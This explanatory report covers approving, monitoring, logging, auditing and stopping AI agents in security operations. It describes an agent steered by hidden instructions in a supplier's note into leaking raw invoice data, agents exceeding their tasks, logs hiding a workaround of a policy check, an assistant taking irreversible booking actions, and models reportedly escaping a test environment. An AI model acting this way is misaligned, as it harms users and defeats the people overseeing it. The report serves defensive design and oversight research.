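*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the design of an approval screen matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

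Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
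| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more evidence, and the benefit of arranging it better is uncertain. After adjustment, the last screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The volunteers were recruited through social media rather than from SOCs. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the problem ran through several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each of the two fullest screens.

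The principles behind the last screen transfer well to incident response. Hossain and colleagues restate the user's restriction word for word, show the exact action that will run, combine its effects with the earlier steps in one statement, and link each statement to its evidence. They also show gaps in the evidence as gaps. In the backup case, an approver would need something like this:

| Item | Example |
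|---|---|
| The restriction that applies | "Payments must keep running", in the payment owner's words |
| The exact command and its target | The text that will run, copied by the program that will run it |
| The combined effect | "The 02:30 payment job logs in with this account. Disabling the account stops the job." |
| The raw evidence, with its age | The login records that point to the laptop, opened in the SIEM and retrieved at 02:19 |
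| What nobody has established | "No one has reached the laptop's owner" |
| The cost of waiting and of undoing | "Eight new servers a minute. Re-enabling takes one minute, but late payments stay late." |
| The default | "If nobody answers by 02:25, block the account everywhere except on the payment server" |

An ordinary program should fill in as much of the approver's screen as possible. If the planner writes all of it, the approver can only check the planner's summary against itself. Hossain and colleagues take their evidence from a monitor that records what the agent did and where each file came from and ignores the agent's description. In a separate test, the monitor recognised 89.2% of 120 unsafe requests. It would not have warned the approver about the rest, so the approver also needs direct access to the logs and a phone number for the payment owner.

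When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions by itself, the share of runs in which one agent took an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Automatic blocking can remove many bad requests before a person has to read them.

Bono's results suggest that human approvers, like reviewer agents, should record a view before they see anyone else's. That takes time, so it makes sense for a decision like disabling the account but not for isolating an ordinary server.

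### Two teams that kept the decision with a person

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how this works on an Amazon team that runs the service carrying requests from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to its language models. The team deals with outages more than attacks, but the decisions are similar.

At 02:33 on a Sunday, an alarm went off because answers from one model were stalling midway. An agent investigated with read-only access to the team's cloud accounts. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a diagnosis, the explanations it had ruled out and a recommended next step, and linked each claim to the query behind it. The on-call engineer read this, weighed the remaining choice between escalating the problem and dealing with a bug, and replied with one sentence.

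Of all the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. If the engineer had to approve every call, the few that might change something would be easy to miss. Exempting reads from approval cuts the number of requests by a factor of about 32. The team also lets the agent draft code for repairs, but a person must review it. For ambiguous judgements, the team uses models from three providers and collects more evidence when they disagree, which is a better use of the models than counting their votes.

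Amazon sells Kiro, and this success story comes from its own developers. A fast diagnosis can also lead to automation bias, because the engineer arrives to find a finished, well-written answer and may accept it without opening the links.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, who keeps Anthropic's Claude models running, is more sceptical about the diagnosis. Palcuie says that Claude is excellent at collecting evidence but cannot yet replace the engineers on call. On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors and would have reported an ordinary software bug. Claude found that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, and that they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud, which brought in a different team.

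Claude is worse at identifying causes. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results in a KV cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. When the cache breaks, the servers repeat a lot of work, and requests and errors rise together on the graphs. Each time, Claude blamed the extra requests and proposed adding servers, when the right response was to repair the cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Adding the lesson to Claude's instructions fixed this case but didn't prevent the same mistake elsewhere.

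Palcuie warns that a new colleague would believe the capacity explanation at once. An approver therefore needs enough experience to think of a cause that isn't in the agent's report. Palcuie also worries that if agents handle the easy incidents and people only confirm the results, people will lose this experience or never gain it. This is an engineer's concern, not a measured effect. A SOC could guard against this loss by having analysts investigate some alerts from the beginning, which would also supply the independent verdicts that Bono's trial shows are valuable.

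Anthropic has since given Claude a larger part in some of this work. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's software builds and tests fail. Those failures are usually much easier to undo than a stopped payment.

### The dispute over approving every step

The practical objection to requiring approval for every action is that it brings back the delay automation was supposed to remove. In *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, Gibson (2026) reports that Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, would let agents isolate a single machine with little or no approval but would narrow their authority as actions become harder to reverse or have wider effects. Managers would decide which business processes can withstand immediate action, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of those actions will be wrong and have to be reversed by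 hand. A SOC that isolates 50 machines a day would then make about one mistake every day or two, which is tolerable for laptops but not for the payment server.

Anthropic's experiment strengthens this side's argument, because a checkpoint that stops one in seven dangerous commands mostly adds delay. It may also be worse than no checkpoint if the agents' designers rely on it and leave out other protections.

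The case for asking people while an agent works is that rules written beforehand also have gaps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared ways of controlling agents that go beyond their task. People who answered requests as the agent worked approved 40.3% of its excessive actions (96 of 238) and stopped the rest. In the first 94 valid submissions, participants who wrote their own permission rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who answered requests. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and a SOC would have specialists write and test them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people judge better in advance than on the spot.

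One possible reason people stopped most bad actions in that experiment, but so few in Anthropic's, is how often they saw one. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers also caught most of those when they had good evidence. Bad plans should be rare in a working SOC, so its approvers are more like Anthropic's testers. Asking approvers less often would help with fatigue, but it would not make bad plans any more common among the plans they see.

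On this evidence, a person should approve a few consequential plans, with enough information and time to reject them, and programs should control the rest. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems. None of these experiments tested experienced responders approving remediation plans during a live incident, so it is unclear how many bad plans they would stop.

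### What official guidance asks for

In May 2026, the US agencies CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and NSA (the National Security Agency) and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this advice rules out an agent that can disable the backup account, even with approval.

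Other parts of the document are less strict. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the agencies also recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, giving agents more autonomy as controls mature, and keeping meaningful human oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions. That advice implies some agents will eventually take such actions.

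The agencies also warn about permissions that a system checks only when it starts, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision later. The same risk applies to human approvals. If an analyst clicks "allow server isolation for this session" at 02:20, a compromised agent could still use that permission at 05:00, so an approval should name its targets and expire.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published separate advice on AI in cyber defence the same month, and this advice is closer to the needs of a SOC. The directorate recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and limits autonomous actions to those that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. Isolating one server fits both descriptions, since it changes the state of a system but is also narrow and reversible. The two recommendations are compatible if people approve that type of action in advance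 and set fixed limits within which the agent can act. Wiping the laptop would need a person's decision each time.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and entered another company's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points before agents act. It also recommended live monitoring and a way to halt agents during an action.

NIST wrote its 2025 incident response guidance (Nelson et al.) for human teams, but it also separates automatic containment from high-impact decisions that leadership may keep. For the backup account, that means agreeing before any incident who can make decisions about the payment process at two in the morning, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer.

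## Testing, recording and undoing what the agents do

Before an organisation lets agents disable accounts without asking anyone, it needs to know how often they would be wrong. Testing each agent alone can't measure this error rate, because an approver that does well on tidy test plans may do badly on plans written by the planner agent it works with.

### Replays and trial runs

The easiest way to test the whole workflow is to replay past incidents. The team gives the agents the alerts and logs from those incidents, as Tsegai and colleagues did in ALERT-BENCH, and compares the agents' decisions with what investigators eventually established. The agents must see only information that existed at the time. If the replayed change register already contains an entry that an administrator filed the next morning, the test will overstate how well the agents perform.

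Replays also penalize agents for finding past attacks that nobody noticed, because those attacks are labeled "harmless". And because a recording doesn't change in response to what the agents do, it won't show that disabling the backup account would stop payments.

A team can avoid hindsight by giving the agents read-only credentials and running them on live alerts alongside its analysts. The agents write their plans to a file, and a senior analyst decides the cases where agents and analysts disagree and checks some of those where they agree. The other analysts shouldn't see the agents' verdicts, since wrong verdicts misled many of the analysts in Bono's trial.

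This method takes a long time to measure how often the agents miss attacks. If they miss none of *n* real attacks, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is about 3/*n*. A SOC therefore needs about 300 attacks without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, which takes a month at ten real attacks a day and almost six years at one a week.

### Planting known errors

The team can get an answer sooner by planting errors. It takes sound findings and plans, puts one known fault in each, and mixes them into the reviewers' normal work. For example, a handoff might report "no approved change" when the register was offline, or a plan might name the wrong account or leave the thief's sessions open. The program that runs commands must recognise and refuse the planted plans, in case a reviewer approves one.

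Suppose a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 90%, but 20 cases is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* from *n* cases, the Wilson interval, is

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96

For a reviewer that catches 18 out of 20 errors, this gives an interval of 70% to 97%, so the reviewer might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of errors. Catching 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to 85% to 93%.

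The test also needs sound plans, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches all 20 errors. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, ran a test of this kind on the logs of coding agents. They changed one entry in each of 115 logs and asked three models and a panel of people whether each log was genuine:

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
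| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 27 |

Gemini caught far more alterations than Claude, mostly because it flagged more logs as altered, including clean ones. It was hardly better at telling the two apart. At the same rates, if 20 of 1,000 response plans were faulty, a reviewer like Gemini would stop 17 faulty plans and 412 sound ones, while a reviewer like Claude would stop about 10 faulty plans and 49 sound ones.

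Planting errors well takes work. Dai and colleagues repaired their alteration script five times, until a strong model shown both versions side by side could no longer tell which was altered. Otherwise, reviewers may catch clumsy editing instead of the fault. For human reviewers, the planted plans should also be rare and arrive during ordinary shifts, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many routine requests. Even with a good script, the result covers only the kinds of error the team thought of.

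The team should also count the errors that get past every reviewer, and repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or tools change. Official advice is that autonomy should grow only as controls mature, so a SOC could grant authority for one type of action at a time.

### Measures that belong together

A SOC can improve any single measure of its agents while making the response worse:

| Measure | How it can improve for a bad reason |
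|---|---|
| Missed attacks | The agents escalate everything, and analysts stop reading carefully |
| Harmful actions | The approver rejects nearly every plan, so the thief stays |
| Time to contain | The agents disable accounts before anyone looks for dependencies |
| Human minutes | The agents close more alerts, or people approve without reading |
| Reversals | Nobody reviews past actions, so nobody finds the ones to reverse |

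Time to contain is especially misleading by itself. An attack that triage dismisses has no containment time, so it is left out of the average. Suppose one version of the workflow contains 50 of 60 test attacks in a median of four minutes, and another contains 58 in a median of six. The first looks faster partly because it missed attacks that would have taken longer. A fairer measure is the share of all attacks contained within, say, ten minutes of the attacker's first action.

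Outcome checks can also miss bad conduct. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored four out of ten for conduct because it had disclosed confidential details about the cause of an outage. In the backup case, the equivalent would be agents containing the attack but leaving a password in a ticket the whole company can read.

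### What the record must contain

When payments stop at 02:30, an engineer has to find out which agent introduced the error, who relied on it and who approved the result. Each question needs different information:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who introduced the error? | Everything each agent received and produced, including raw search results and their times |
| Who relied on it? | Links from each message to the messages and evidence behind it |
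| Who approved it? | The approver's identity, what the approver saw, the exact commands and the time limit |
| What ran? | The commands as executed, the credential used, and the system's state before and after |
| What happened in between? | Refusals, retries and failed searches, with the versions of the model, instructions and policy |

In the framework of *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking a log against a rule can find that the system complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. If the rule is "the payment owner must approve changes to this account" and the log has no field for the approver, nobody can tell whether the system complied, however many events the log holds. The paper also gives the example of an agent that sends an email with a person's approval. If the log omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier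 version, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected the email or worked around the check.

Delay is a poor reason to keep sparse records of what agents do. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident entry added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Append-only logs and separate identities

The log should be append-only, like AIDA's ledger. In a hash chain, each entry stores a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an entry later invalidates every hash that follows and makes the tampering visible. Digital signatures also let outsiders verify who wrote the entries.

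None of this makes the entries true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a program that runs coding agents, then made aider omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28. They also found real omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used research tool. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused it and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. These or similar refusals left gaps in 19 of 28 logs from one set of runs.

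A second log, written by a different program, exposes such gaps. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the agent program and the model from outside. By comparing the two logs, they detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. A SOC already has some independent records, such as the account server's own log of who disabled what. It should store them where the agents' credentials don't give access.

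*Janus* (2026) describes a system that records the evidence for each action in a signed log before it allows the action. An auditor can use the log to work out every decision again offline. If the logging program crashes, the action waits. However, the system can't detect whether an attacker controls the logger. That would require outside witnesses or published copies of the log's hashes.

Each agent also needs its own identity. If they all share one credential, the account server records only that "the SOC agent" disabled the backup account. *AUDITA* (2026) builds on an older result from distributed computing. When every participant signs its messages into tamper-evident logs that others audit, auditors can trace a detected fault to the participant that caused it and clear the others of false accusations. In the backup case, the triage agent's signed note would still contain "probably",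 so nobody could blame that agent when the planner wrote "confirmed".

Investigations collect personal data, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that nobody can fulfil a person's legal request to be forgotten if the log doesn't allow deletion. One compromise is to keep the personal data in a separate store, where it can be deleted, and put only a code for it in the log.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

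Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The usual test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by agent teams, mostly on web research and general questions. In each run, experts marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The table shows how often different methods found the responsible agent and the exact step.

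| Method | Hand-built teams: agent | Step | Generated teams: agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| EMFA, a specialised method using GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 68% | 36% | 65% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

The first two rows come from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, EMFA, starts at the failed result, traces back through the messages that contributed to it, and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. It then selects up to four suspect steps and has the model judge which correction would have prevented the failure. Without the tracing, EMFA found the right step in only 2% of the runs by hand-built teams. With a log that already links each message to its sources,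 the model would not have to guess those links.

The last two rows are from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Current models with a plain prompt roughly match the specialised method on an older model. The comparison is loose because the study's percentages are consistent with a test on only about half of the runs. For the hand-built teams that would be 28 runs, so the true rate behind the 36% could be anywhere from 21% to 54%.

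Better logs make it easier to find the step that caused a run to fail. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received. A model that could search these records found the faulty step 30% of the time. When the researchers removed the inputs and the description of the system, the rate fell to 17%. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised it from 30% to 33%. In all these tests, the model knew the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, the 30% fell to 26%, and a SOC that knows only that payments stopped is closer to this case.

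Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about who is responsible. In a study by Chen and colleagues, experts' agreement before they conferred was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Definitions also differ. Suppose the planner changes "probably stolen" to "stolen" and the approver doesn't open the evidence. Under the Who&When definition, the planner made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would choose the approver, because its job was to catch the mistake and the incident was still recoverable until the approver's check.

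To make repairs, a SOC needs both answers, since it may want to fix both the planner's summary and the approver's access to evidence. An engineer can reasonably start reading from a model's answer, but models get about half or more of the steps wrong, so the answer is not reliable enough to justify assigning blame or switching off an agent automatically.

### Undoing an action

Before each change, the workflow should save the old setting and prepare the command that restores it. But restoring the old setting is often the wrong way to undo a security action. Re-enabling the backup account at 02:35 would restart payments but also let the thief back in, because the account was already compromised before the agents acted. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for rollback to the "last known safe state", which here means changing the password and ending open sessions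 before payments resume.

An undo command can go out of date like any other. If staff have moved some payment jobs to a new account by hand, switching the old account back on could run those payments twice, so the workflow has to check the system's current state before a rollback. The team should also rehearse each rollback on a test system before it allows agents to take the action.

Some actions cannot be undone. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. Designers can sometimes replace such an action with a reversible one, for example by quarantining a file instead of deleting it. Otherwise, the team can plan how to make up for the harm, for example by authorizing someone to pay a supplier by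 hand after a missed payment deadline.

### AIR, a system for incidents that agents cause

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents Agent Incident Response, a system that detects and repairs damage by an agent while the agent is working. Each rule in the system has three parts: a trigger that names a tool, a plain-language description of what would count as an incident, and a remedy. One rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. It checks whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder and, if so, the remedy is to delete the copy and look for others.

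After each use of the tool, the agent compares the state of its environment with the check. If it finds an incident, it carries out the remedy and ends its original task. It then writes a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 in three settings. The totals below are sums of their published results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Blocked afterwards by a new rule |
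|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that had a possible remedy | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Uses a web browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The browser agent succeeded in 98% of detected incidents with the written remedies, but in 77% when it had to devise its own. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent failed to finish 27 of its 35. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

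AIR acts after the damage, and in 18 of the 25 categories for the coding agent no remedy was possible. For example, reading a sensitive file can't be undone. The researchers also wrote the rules by hand from the same risk categories they tested. With rules written by GPT-5, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and some remedies, such as "restore deleted file", were impossible.

Incidents for the coding agent fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0 over three rounds, but each round used the same 100 tasks. This shows that the new rules stop repeat incidents, but it is little evidence that they prevent new kinds.

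A SOC would need to change two features of the design. First, the agent that caused the incident also judges whether one occurred, so the same misunderstanding can affect both the action and the check. Xiao and colleagues tested only single agents, but in a team a different agent or an ordinary program could run the check. Second, AIR ends the original task. If it detected that disabling the backup account had stopped payments, it might restore them correctly but then abandon the search for the thief.

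### Stopping the agents without dropping the containment

An emergency stop can cause the same trouble. Suppose an analyst sees the agents disabling the wrong accounts and stops them all after they have blocked the thief on 20 of 40 servers. The thief keeps access to the other 20, and any block that an agent has to renew every few minutes will lapse.

The stop procedure therefore needs an order:

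1. Revoke every agent's permission to make changes and end its open sessions, but leave existing blocks in place.
2. Cancel the queued actions, so that nothing runs when the agents restart.
3. List what finished, what didn't start, and which commands went out without a reply. For the last group, look at the system instead of sending the command again.
4. Have a person decide whether to complete the containment, hold it or undo it.

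If the person chooses to complete the approved block, a small ordinary program can apply it to the remaining 20 servers, using a credential that allows nothing else. This program must not depend on the agents or on the company that supplies their model. The SOC should also practise the stop halfway through a simulated incident, when a stop is most likely to go wrong.

### Working without the agents

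People who take over from the agents may face a harder problem than the original attack. Boris Tane, who has started a company around the idea, proposes that agents respond first and page a person only when they can't solve a problem. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. When it doesn't, people inherit the agents' failed fixes along with the original fault. They can start from the list from the stop procedure.

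They also need their own administrator accounts, which no agent can disable, and written steps and phone numbers that are available even if the network is down. They need a plan for the volume of alerts, too. Eight analysts who spend five minutes on each alert can handle 768 in an eight-hour shift. If 10,000 arrive in a day, the SOC has to decide beforehand which ones to leave. It could, for instance, put alerts on backup and payment systems first.

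Written fallback steps don't help much if nobody has followed them for a year. A SOC could run one shift a month without agents and record how long the analysts take and what they miss. This would also help maintain the diagnostic experience that Palcuie fears engineers will lose. If the results get worse from month to month, the SOC can't rely on the fallback, and the agents should have less authority until the staff have practised.

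### Who answers for what agents approve

Suppose a triage agent, a planner and an approver agree on a wrong diagnosis, and payments to a supplier stop before any person has seen the case. The organisation is still responsible, because an agent has no job or money to lose and can't put things right with the supplier. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, the Australian addendum asks agencies for clear human accountability and auditable records of decisions.

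A SOC can keep a signed authority for each type of action that agents may approve alone. The authority names the people responsible, because "the organisation" is too vague to be useful at 02:30. For disabling the backup account when files are being encrypted, the payment owner would sign to accept the risk of stopped payments. The head of the SOC would sign to confirm that the test results justify the authority, and would answer for that judgement. The engineer who runs the agents would answer for whether they stayed within the authority's limits. The authority should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the model changes.

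The analyst on duty should be responsible only for decisions they were asked to make, with enough evidence and time to refuse. Otherwise the organisation can blame whoever was on shift for an action that nobody asked them about. A supplier may owe compensation under its contract, but it didn't decide to connect the agents to the payment system. If nobody signed an authorisation for the agents, the executives who let them run without one are responsible.
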